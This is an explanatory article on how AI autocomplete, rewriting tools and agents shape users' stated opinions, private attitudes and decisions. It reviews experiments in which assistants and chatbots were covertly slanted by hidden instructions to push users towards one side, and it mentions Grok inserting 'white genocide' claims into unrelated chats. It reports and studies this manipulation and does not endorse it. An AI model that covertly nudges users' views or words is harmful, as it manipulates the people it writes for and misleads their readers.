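# How AI Systems That Write and Act for People Shape Their Opinions, Decisions and Values

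## What it means to let an AI system speak or decide for you

Delegating to an AI system means letting it do part of an act that counts as the user's own, such as wording a message or choosing a product. The early forms were spelling correction and, later, the short ready-made replies that Gmail shows under an email. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write the whole message. In 2026 Meta and OpenAI released assistants that can also send it or spend the user's money. Researchers want to know whether the leanings of such systems influence what their users say, do and believe.

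This invented example shows how much a person can hand over to an AI system. Tom emails everyone on his street to propose closing it to cars on Saturdays. He asks each household what it thinks and whether it will contribute $40 for barriers. His neighbour Ruth is lukewarm about the idea, and she could answer in five ways.

1. She types the reply herself: "Not sure about this. My dad comes on Saturdays and he can't walk far. Could we try it for a month first?"
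2. She types with autocomplete switched on. After "I think it" the words "sounds great" appear in grey. She presses the tab key and carries on: "but my dad comes on Saturdays and he can't walk far. Could we try it for a month first?"
3. She types her first version and asks a chatbot to make it friendlier. The result reads: "Thank you so much for organising this! I love the idea. My one small worry is parking when my dad visits, so perhaps we could begin with a trial month?"
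4. She pastes in Tom's email with two notes, "dad visits Saturdays" and "trial month?", and asks for a reply. The draft opens with "I'm fully in favour of the plan." She skims it and presses send.
5. An agent with access to her email and her bank card finds Tom's message, replies that she is in, and pays the $40. Ruth learns of it from a notification at lunch.

Autocomplete chose only two of Ruth's words, but those words expressed her opinion. The friendlier rewrite reduced her doubt to "one small worry" and presented her father's bad legs as a parking problem. When she sent only notes, she gave no opinion, so the software supplied one. The agent acted without any new input from her that day, using a permission she had given weeks before.

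### Magnitude and autonomy

All but the first of these are usually called AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines the term as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. This excludes a chat with Siri or Alexa, because those assistants do not represent another person. The paper also excludes the ranking of a news feed, which affects communication only indirectly.

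They list several dimensions along which such systems differ, including the medium, the goal for which the system optimises messages, and whether it serves the sender or the receiver. Two matter most for delegation. *Magnitude* is the extent of the change to the message, from a corrected spelling to an entirely new text. *Autonomy* is the degree to which the system can operate without the sender's supervision. (This is autonomy as a property of software. Whether the user's own autonomy suffers is a separate, philosophical question.)

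| How Ruth answers | Magnitude | Autonomy | What Ruth still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types alone | None | None | Everything |
| Autocomplete | A few words | Low | Writes the rest, accepts or ignores each suggestion |
| AI rewrite | Most of the wording | Low | Supplies facts and a stance, checks the result |
| AI draft from notes | All of the wording, and the stance | Low | Supplies two facts, checks the result |
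| Agent | The whole reply, and the payment | High | Gives a general permission |

Magnitude increases with each row, while autonomy stays low until the last row and then jumps. The two don't have to rise together. In *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication*, Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues (2025) distinguish four kinds of system by whether magnitude and autonomy are each high or low. They class Gmail's Smart Reply as high in magnitude and low in autonomy because it can supply the wording, but the user chooses the reply and sends it. Their example of low magnitude and high autonomy comes from an experiment in which researchers slightly altered people's facial expressions during video calls without telling them, and nobody supervised the changes.

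They found little research on high magnitude combined with high autonomy, so they built a prototype. Two people each chat with an agent that stands in for the other person, and the agents pass information between them. One proposed use is in political arguments, where the agents would leave out angry outbursts and pass on only the core claims, in sympathetic wording. This might well make the arguments calmer, but it would also be a *distortion*, a systematic difference between what the users would have conveyed alone and what the assisted exchange conveys. The designers would have built this distortion in deliberately.

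An AI system with little autonomy leaves people in control only to the extent that they check what it writes. Ruth could have struck out "I'm fully in favour", but she skimmed past it. Some evidence suggests that people feel a difference when the system writes more of the text. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dhillon and colleagues that compared suggestions of different lengths. Sentence-length suggestions did not improve the writing. Paragraph-length suggestions improved both quality and productivity, but the writers felt less ownership of the text and less satisfaction with it.

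### How common it is

Rewriting is the most common of Ruth's options, at least among ChatGPT users who want help with writing. In about two thirds of writing requests, users ask the system to edit, critique or translate text they supply, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of usage data from 2025. Writing requests had fallen from 36 to 24 percent of all messages as the total number of messages grew, but they still made up about 40 percent of messages sent for work.

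*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that by late 2024 AI systems had helped to write roughly 18 percent of the text in consumer complaints about financial services, up to 24 percent in corporate press releases and nearly 14 percent in United Nations press releases. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that the share of papers with such signs in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical research, had reached almost 90 percent by the end of December 2025. That figure includes papers where AI was used only for light editing. None of these estimates shows whether the help changed anyone's message.

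Agents reached a large public only in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its agent Muse in the United States on September 8. Muse can fill out forms and negotiate for the user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). The same report contrasts a tool that helps draft an email with an agent that could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the answer by itself. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). But some weeks after the launch, a little over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data seen by The Information for *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* (2026).

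OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. On December 2 the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month; they had previously cost $100 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, and Dots will soon have their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

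People can easily overestimate how much they decide when they approve an AI agent's action. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of an agent, called a Dot, that notices a price cut on a television the user bought recently, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user makes the final decision, but by then the agent has already chosen which purchase to look into and which option to propose.

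### Four things that can shift

When Ruth's reply differs from the one she would have typed alone, the software may have changed her mind, but the difference doesn't prove it. There are four separate things to check. Her *expressed opinion* is the view stated in the text or action that goes out under her name. Her *held attitude* is the view she reports when asked separately, usually in a survey after the task. The *perceived opinion* is the view that Tom and the other readers attribute to her. The *decision* is what she, or the agent acting for her, does.

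Any one of them can change without the others. Suppose Ruth sends the rewrite that says "I love the idea", and this changes only her expressed opinion. When asked in private, she is as doubtful as before. Tom has known her for years and takes the line as politeness, and she votes at the street meeting as she always would have.

Or suppose she ignores every suggestion and types her own doubtful reply, but reading "sounds great" a few times has left her slightly warmer towards the plan. Her reply doesn't show that change in attitude. Hancock and colleagues note that Gmail's three suggested replies prime certain words and meanings whether or not the sender uses them. Experiments can test whether this priming also changes people's attitudes.

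AI rewording can change how readers perceive a person's opinion even when the stated position stays the same. A smoother, more formal version of the same doubts might lead a newcomer to take Ruth for a firm opponent. Readers also take the AI's involvement into account when they know about it. Hancock and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants whose conversations went badly held their partners less responsible if the partners had used suggested replies. By contrast, readers still blame the writer, not the spellchecker, for spelling mistakes.

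Suppose Ruth agrees to buy the barriers and leaves the choice to an agent, which orders the set at the top of the search results. She would have picked a cheaper one. The agent's decision has changed how the money is spent without changing anyone's view of the street closure, including Ruth's.

The separation also appears in experimental data. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Argyle and colleagues, in which an AI system rephrased messages in political discussions to make them more polite and more attentive to the other side. Partners rated the conversations more highly, but the participants' policy positions did not systematically shift.

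Huq and colleagues instead studied how people decide whom to talk to. They had 711 Americans discuss divisive topics in small chat rooms over four three-minute rounds, and let them change rooms. Some participants received AI suggestions based on their own stance, and segregation by opinion stayed about the same in those sessions. Segregation fell when the suggestions also took the rest of the group's views into account, even though many participants adopted few or none of them. Instructing people to consider the group's views when writing, without AI suggestions, had no detectable effect on who talked with whom.

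A study that analyses only the finished texts can therefore show a change in the opinions expressed, but not what users think or how they come across. To learn those things, researchers have to ask users separately about their views and ask readers for their impressions of the users.

### Arguing with the user and speaking as the user

Most public worry about persuasive AI concerns chatbots that argue, but a writing assistant suggests, drafts or revises text that the user sends as their own. The communication scholars Sundar and Lee classify a chatbot as a "converser", a party to the exchange, and a system that auto-corrects text or suggests replies as a "co-author" (reproduced in Guerrero-Solé, 2022, *IMAGINE*).

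If a chatbot tells Ruth that car-free streets are good for children, she can see that the claim isn't her own, and she can ask for evidence or close the window. When a writing assistant suggests "sounds great" halfway through her sentence, the phrase is written as if she were speaking and gives no reason she could dispute. She can accept it with one keystroke, while refusing it takes a little effort. Researchers use the term *latent persuasion* for a shift in users' views caused by a system that makes some opinions easier to express than others, without arguing for them.

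Tom is no better placed, because senders commonly do not disclose the AI's involvement, as Hancock and colleagues point out, and the recipient presumably takes the words as the sender's. The two roles do overlap in practice, since Ruth can ask a chatbot what it thinks of the plan and then have it write her reply in the same window.

### Where a model's leanings come from

A system can favour one side of a question without anyone having chosen that side, because it picks up patterns from its training text. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, across a large body of writing. If most people who wrote "I think it" about a friend's plan continued with something warm, the model will suggest warm continuations. Hancock and colleagues warned that AI systems were likely to replicate and amplify the biases in existing human communication. They also cite a study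 that found suggested replies in text messaging to be overly positive.

Training on human ratings can also turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If raters favour a warm reply over a cool one 55 times in 100, the gap in reward between the two replies, in the standard mathematical set-up, is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. Tuning multiplies the odds of the warm reply by *e* raised to the power of that gap divided by β, a number that controls how close the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that used to produce the two replies equally often would produce the warm one about 88 percent of the time. Actual training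 may stop short of this theoretical end point.

A company that builds a product on a model usually adds its own instructions before every conversation, and the user never sees them. An instruction like "Be upbeat and keep it short" is harmless in a customer-service tool. In Ruth's case it could be enough to cut her father out of the email, though whoever wrote it probably wasn't thinking of emails about street closures. Such instructions can also be used to bias the model deliberately. Researchers have used them to make an assistant favor a chosen side and measure the effect on people writing with it.

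### Reading the results

Experiments on these questions mostly report their results in one of two ways. The *effect size*, written *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, or spread, of individual scores. Suppose people who wrote without AI rate the street closure at 50 on a 0–100 scale, people who wrote with a favourable assistant rate it at 54.4, and the standard deviation is 20. Then *d* = 4.4 / 20 = 0.22. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the assisted group scores higher than about 59 percent of the unassisted group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The groups still overlap heavily, so if one person is chosen at random from each, the assisted person will have the higher score about 56 percent of the time.

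An *average marginal effect* is measured in the units of the original scale. On a 100-point scale, a value of +4.5 means that AI assistance raised the outcome by 4.5 points on average. This is easier to picture than *d*, but comparing the two requires knowing the standard deviation. An effect of 4.5 points is a *d* of 0.30 if the standard deviation is 15, and 0.15 if it is 30. The average would be the same whether everyone shifted by 4.5 points or one person in ten shifted by 45 and the rest didn't change.

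Effects of this size would be hard to notice in any single email. They matter more when one assistant writes for many people, because the shifts all go in the same direction instead of cancelling out. If a population is evenly split around the midpoint of a scale and everyone moves by a *d* of 0.22, about 59 percent end up on the favoured side.

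## Autocomplete that favours one side of an issue

The *d* of 0.22 in the street-closure example matches a shift that *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) measured in people who had written a single online post. Their writing assistant favoured one side of a public question, and they moved towards that side both in the post and in a survey afterwards. Earlier studies had suggested that slanted suggestions could influence film and restaurant reviews, but it was still unclear whether they could also affect opinions on public issues.

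### The social media experiment

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to discuss whether social media is good for society by replying to a post on a mock-up of the discussion site Reddit. Replies had to be at least five sentences long. The researchers chose this topic because anyone can write about it and it isn't so controversial that nobody would change their mind.

About a third of the participants wrote alone. The others had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, OpenAI's strongest language model at the time. The assistant favoured social media for one group and opposed it for the other. Whenever a participant stopped typing for three quarters of a second, a continuation of at least two sentences appeared in grey, letter by letter. The participant could accept it one word at a time with the tab key, ask for a different one, or carry on typing.

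The slant came from instructions that participants never saw. With each request, the software added a prefix to the participant's draft instructing the model to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. In early trials, when a participant had already argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3's suggestions supported that side instead. The researchers therefore added an infix, a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, to write one more sentence on the chosen side. Independent raters checked a sample of the suggestions and judged that 86 percent of the complete sentences supported the intended side, compared with 62 percent of the suggestions that finished a sentence the participant had begun.

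To measure the opinions expressed in the posts, 500 judges labelled them sentence by sentence, marking whether each sentence argued that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When two judges labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84 percent of the time.

People who wrote without an assistant were slightly critical of social media, arguing that it is bad in 38 percent of their sentences and good in 28 percent. The favourable assistant multiplied the odds that a sentence was favourable by 2.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data well) of 1.83 to 2.30. The critical assistant multiplied the odds that a sentence was critical by 2.0, with an interval of 1.79 to 2.24. Doubling the odds raises a share of 28 percent to about 44 percent. Averaged over whole posts, the shift in each direction was about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5).

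Participants' own attitudes also shifted, but by less than the opinions in their posts. In the survey after the task, 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. On a numerical scale, that shift was a *d* of 0.22, and the critical assistant shifted attitudes the other way by 0.19. These effects aren't strictly comparable with those in the posts, because a single survey answer is a noisier measure than a whole post, and noise shrinks *d*. Even so, participants probably changed their minds less than their posts suggested.

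The control group had no assistant, so comparing against it alone can't show whether the slant or simply having an assistant changed what people said. But the two versions pushed people in opposite directions, and having an assistant can't by itself explain that.

Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without help and another 25 percent jointly with the model, typically by starting a sentence and accepting the model's ending. They accepted 11.5 percent of sentences whole. Use of the model varied widely. About one participant in four accepted none of its suggestions, while for one in ten it wrote more than three quarters of the post.

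Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who shared the model's view, 10 percent thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only about 20 percent of those who disagreed, and 34 percent of those who agreed, thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. These groupings are rough because the researchers asked people about their initial views only at the end, and the assistant had affected those recollections too, by 14 percent of a standard deviation.

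### Latent persuasion

Jakesch and colleagues named this kind of influence latent persuasion and compared it to default settings. A pre-ticked box on a form changes what people choose because leaving it ticked is less work than unticking it. Slanted suggestions influence opinions in much the same way.

They point out that the analogy has limits. Anyone who looks at the form can see the tick, but a language model's leanings may be hidden from its users and even its developers, and may vary with the product and context. Users of a slanted model also pass the slant on to their own readers.

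The word "latent" can mislead, because GPT-3's suggestions did contain arguments. Its hidden instructions asked it to explain why social media is good or bad. The results may simply reflect people reading several points in favour of one side and finding some of them convincing, with autocomplete being just the way those points reached them.

### Autocomplete against a list of arguments

Largely the same team tested this explanation in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

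In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group wrote without autocomplete after reading a fixed list of the AI's arguments. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones.

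The autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than the people who wrote alone, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is nearly an eighth of the scale's range. If the standard deviation was 1.25 points, a half-point difference would be a *d* of 0.4, about double the effect in the social media experiment.

Autocomplete also shifted people's views more than the list did, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect. The format contributed too, but it is harder to say how, because the two conditions differed in several ways. Participants saw a fixed list before they started writing and could skim it if they were in a hurry. The suggestions appeared mid-sentence, continued what the person had just typed, and kept coming. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to isolate a psychological mechanism, and several remain possible.

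In the second experiment, 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions now came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from the death penalty essays. When a participant typed "In my view", the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

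This time the researchers had asked for people's opinions weeks before the writing task. Jakesch and colleagues had avoided asking beforehand because they worried that people who had just stated a view would feel bound to stick to it. A gap of weeks reduces that risk and allows researchers to compare each person's views before and after the task. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards the AI's side, while those who wrote without it did not. The effect held across a range of issues, some far more divisive than social media, and with slants in both political directions.

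Participants were no better at spotting the slant than they had been in 2023. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News.

### People who accepted nothing

Dolan reports that roughly 30 percent of participants in the 2026 paper's testing experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and that their attitudes shifted too. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports the same shift on the other topics among people who used none of the AI's text. Williams-Ceci concluded that just seeing the suggestions may be enough to change people's attitudes.

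That may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall shift. Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment alike on average, so a later difference between the whole groups must come from the treatment or from chance. This doesn't hold for the people who accepted nothing, because they made that choice after the suggestions had started to appear. Some members of the control group would also have refused every suggestion, but nobody knows which ones, because they were never shown any. Comparing the refusers with the whole control group therefore means comparing them with a group that includes people who would have accepted suggestions.

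Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their results in this way without realising it. In the testing experiment, suppose the suggestions had no effect on anyone, and the average answer in both groups was 3. Fluent writers need less help, so more of them refuse it. If fluent writers also did well in school exams and tend to approve of testing, the refusers might average 3.4. The assistant would then appear to have moved them by 0.4 points, even though they already held that view.

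The reported shift among refusers could equally be too small. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the refusers in the testing experiment were mostly opponents of tests and started at an average of 2.6, a real shift of 0.4 would only bring them level with the control group, and the comparison would show no effect.

Having earlier answers from the same people helps account for where they started, but not for how their answers would have changed anyway. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. If the people who refused the suggestions were mainly firm opponents of the AI's position, their answers would tend to move towards it even if the assistant had no effect. The fair comparison is with control participants who started at the same point and would also have ignored the suggestions.

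The overall average can't settle the matter either. It would shift by half a point if everyone moved by half a point, but also if the 70 percent who accepted suggestions moved by about 0.7 points and the rest stayed where they were.

There is some other evidence that suggestions influence people who don't accept them. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) found that the topics an assistant suggested tended to turn up in people's essays even after allowing for the text they had accepted. But people choose how much text to accept after they see the suggestions, so that analysis has a similar weakness. A cleaner experiment would show suggestions that nobody can accept, so that researchers could compare the whole assisted group with the whole control group.

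### Warnings

The second experiment tested whether telling people about the slant would reduce its effect. Some participants got a warning about the bias before they started writing, and others got an explanation immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, according to Dolan. Scientific American quotes Mor Naaman, the study's senior researcher, as saying "nothing helped". The team had expected the warning to work, partly because similar warnings had shown some success against misinformation.

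Warnings do work on people who talk to a persuasive chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. The subject was housing policy in one experiment and one of 15 political questions in the other. Without a warning, opinions moved about 8.4 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. A short notice that such systems can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively cut this movement by 48 percent (interval 37 to 60). In the second experiment, also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference.

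*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was 28 percent less effective at correcting people's mistaken beliefs when they were first given brief messages implying that it was biased towards the opposing party. These people also pushed back more during the conversation.

The contrast between chatbots and autocomplete makes some sense, because people who distrust a chatbot know which words to discount, whereas people writing with autocomplete quickly mix its suggestions with their own words.

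However, no experiment described here compared the two directly, and they differed in many other ways, including the wording of the warnings. The autocomplete experiment may also have been too small to detect a partial benefit. Its 1,097 participants were split among at least four conditions: no assistant, assistant alone, assistant with a warning, and assistant with a debriefing. If the groups were equal, each had about 270 people. With groups of that size, chance alone will often produce differences of about 0.1 in *d*, the same as the change from halving an effect of 0.2. The earlier survey makes the comparison more precise than this calculation implies. Still, the experiment detected no reduction, which does not prove that warnings are useless.

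Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would need to appear next to each biased suggestion. Naaman writes down what he thinks before he turns to AI for help, so that he knows the idea started with him.

### Strong slants, paid writers and a single sitting

In most products, nobody has set the autocomplete to favour one side of an issue such as fracking. Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong slant to find out what such systems could do, and that most deployed models would be less one-sided. They add that their experiment also understates the problem in some ways, because participants used the assistant only once, whereas real users come back every day and millions of them share the same model. These are reasons to care about a small effect if there is one, but they don't show that a weak slant has any effect on the person writing.

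The best evidence on whether language models sway people without being instructed to comes from chatbots, and it suggests that they don't. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had voters discuss a policy issue with a model. Models instructed to argue one side moved opinions by more than 10 percentage points compared with models given no such instruction. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, although many of them lean to one side when asked about policy. The data ruled out any effect large enough to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful one.

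Before Jakesch and colleagues added the infix, GPT-3 tended to follow the writer's opinion once it was clear, which also suggests that ordinary autocomplete is less slanted in use. An assistant without hidden instructions would probably influence the first sentence most, when it has little text to work from, and the fifth less. This tendency offers little protection if someone deliberately chooses a side. Two short instructions were enough to make GPT-3 write for or against social media, and Naaman, in a statement that Scientific American quotes, called built-in bias "a very plausible scenario".

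Participants may also have guessed the purpose of the study and given the answers the researchers seemed to want. When Jakesch and colleagues asked what the study was about, about 14 percent mentioned the assistant's effect on people's opinions. To produce the whole shift of 0.22 standard deviations by themselves, those people would each have had to move by about 1.6, which is hard to believe. A few others may have guessed without saying so. The first research team also avoided asking the key question straight after the writing task, and the second hid it among unrelated questions.

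The participants were also paid $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, so accepting suggestions was a way to finish sooner. This explains part of the effect on the posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted by 0.38 towards the model's side, and people who took four to six minutes shifted by 0.20. Since writing five sentences doesn't take five minutes, Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience can't explain the whole effect. The comparison has the same flaw as the one with refusers, because the assistant affects how long people take. People also hurry outside experiments, for example when they answer email. A bigger difference from everyday writing may be that nobody the participants knew would read their posts, whereas Ruth has to face her neighbours and so has more reason to check what she writes.

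The main weakness of both studies is that they didn't measure how long the change in opinion lasted, because people answered the survey in the same sitting as the writing task. The earlier survey in the second experiment shows that opinions had changed since then, but not whether the change lasted after the session. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift was probably temporary.

A chatbot experiment on the same topic suggests how quickly such a shift might fade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a pilot that paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the others it had instructions to give both sides. The first group's attitudes were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable at the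 time, close to the size of the shifts in the 2023 experiment. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. A writing assistant's effect might last longer, since people tend to remember what they have written themselves, but nobody has shown that it does. Users of a real assistant would in any case keep seeing new suggestions.

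### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues studied those repeated encounters. They start from an incident in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball. Users noticed at once, and the researchers wanted to know what a company could achieve by being more discreet.

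Researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get used to it, and the researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same policy.

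The chatbot had a secret instruction to mention basic income in passing when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and to add one or two sentences for or against it. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no natural opening came up.

| | Eight weeks of covert slant | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (interval −0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
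| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in users' rating of the chatbot as "trying to persuade", in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The percentage points come from treating answers to one survey question as votes in an imaginary referendum, with neutral answers counted as votes against. The 1-point covert shift is compatible with no effect. On the more precise attitude scale, the effect narrowly passed the test for statistical significance that the researchers had registered beforehand.

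Part of the explanation is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. Even with these changes, 40 percent of the group never saw a mention.

The rarity of these conversations doesn't fully explain the small effect. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation with an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its average effect on them was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings later had more than twice as many slanted conversations as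 people with few openings, but their opinions moved no further.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to be more forceful to have much effect, and that people would then be more likely to notice. Even people in the covert group rated the service as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers still see some danger, because a very small shift could matter in a close election. Naaman makes the same point about autocomplete, saying that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough.

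### From a chatbot to a writing assistant

The figure of 1 percentage point is not a good estimate of the real-world effect of slanted autocomplete, partly because the chatbot showed people much less slant than the writing assistants did. In the social media experiment, the assistant suggested an opinion at almost every pause while people wrote a post entirely about the issue. The chatbot slipped in a sentence or two every few weeks. Someone who writes a long message about basic income with a slanted assistant would see far more slant in ten minutes than most of the covert group saw in eight weeks.

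But people don't often write long messages about basic income, so an autocomplete slanted on a single policy would also have few chances to suggest slanted text. On the service that Velez and colleagues ran, 0.04 percent of conversations were about abortion and 0.3 percent about immigration. An autocomplete with a more general leaning would have far more chances. An assistant that favours agreement, like the one that offered Ruth "sounds great", can suggest agreeing to almost any proposal.

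The timing of the surveys also differed. Both autocomplete studies measured attitudes soon after people finished writing, and Velez and colleagues did the same after the open conversation. But people in their covert group might have last seen basic income mentioned days or weeks before the final survey. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations, three times the overall effect. The researchers chose this subgroup after seeing the results, and people fell into it because of what they chose to talk about. The finding therefore only hints that some of the gap between the autocomplete experiments and the field experiment arose because people in the field experiment had more time to forget.

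The chatbot argued against what each person already thought, except for the few who had been neutral, whereas Jakesch and colleagues assigned the slant at random. Many of their participants so received suggestions they agreed with, and these participants accepted more suggestions than the others did. Some of the shift in their experiment may therefore have come from mild supporters becoming stronger ones, which could be easier than getting people to change sides.

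The most important difference is that autocompleted text becomes part of what the user says to others, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about the job market and gets a remark about basic income hasn't said anything about basic income to anyone. Velez and colleagues could measure only held attitudes, because their chatbot wasn't writing on the user's behalf. Autocomplete had a larger effect on the opinions people expressed in their writing (*d* = 0.5) than on their survey answers (*d* of about 0.2). After eight weeks, a slanted assistant could have barely changed its users' private views but changed a good deal of what they sent to other people. To test this, researchers would have to put slanted autocomplete into people's ordinary email for weeks, keep the messages, and ask the senders later what they think.

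## How suggestions change what writers think about

The autocomplete experiments measured people's opinions after they had finished writing, so the results don't show how suggestions that people could ignore influenced them. To find out, Bhat and colleagues studied the writing process by interviewing 19 people about essays they had just written with a slanted assistant and analysing keystroke logs from 1,291 other sessions.

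The logs come from the 2023 social media experiment, so they are not independent evidence. Jakesch and colleagues had published the logs of all 1,506 sessions. Bhat's team removed incomplete recordings and outliers, which left 462 people who wrote alone, 423 who had the favourable assistant and 406 who had the critical one.

For the new interviews, participants from the US and UK answered the same question, with an assistant that either praised or criticised social media. Straight afterwards, each joined a video call and watched a replay of the session that included the grey suggestions. The interviewer paused the replay at certain moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking.

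### From a suggestion to a finished sentence

Bhat and colleagues found that people got their ideas by responding to suggested text instead of searching their own memories. They call this *reactive writing* and describe three steps, all of which one participant, P7, went through.

One participant, P7, had planned to write that social media helps people with particular interests find each other, and was thinking of hobbies and philosophical debates. When P7 started typing, the assistant began suggesting similar text. P7's attention moved from working out a point to reading one, a step the researchers call *attention capture*. P6, a trained writer, resented this: "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." P6 started typing fast enough to stop the suggestions from appearing.

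P7 then decided what to keep. The researchers call this step *agreement-governed inclusion*, because people mainly asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion. P7 accepted two sentences, including one about social media connecting people from around the world. P7 said they were a little generic and not what P7 would have written, but they didn't contradict the plan.

The last step is *post-hoc personalisation*. After accepting a general claim, P7 felt a need to explain it and wrote about personal experience to show how social media connects people. P7 had started with an experience and was looking for a way to express it, but now used the experience to support the claim.

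Participant P7 also deleted "overall" from the suggested phrase "overall, social media is good for society" because they doubted that the good outweighed the bad. The remaining text, "social media is good for society", is at least as positive as the original and gives readers no hint of that doubt, though Bhat's team count the edit as a more qualified stance.

P7's essay stayed fairly close to the plan. P15 had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Suggestions sometimes influenced even the writers who rejected them. P5 and P12 disagreed with what they saw and wrote arguments against it, so the suggestions still determined what they wrote about.

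These accounts are detailed, but they come from people explaining their own thoughts afterward. All 19 had used an assistant, so the interviews can't show how often people writing without one lose their train of thought or depart from a plan.

### Time spent reading suggestions

The logs give some idea of how much attention the suggestions took. People with an assistant accepted about 31 percent of their text from it on average, but took only about 7.5 percent less time than people writing alone (248 or 250 seconds, depending on the assistant's slant, compared with 269). The median user accepted 28 words of a 112-word essay and spent about 10 percent less time.

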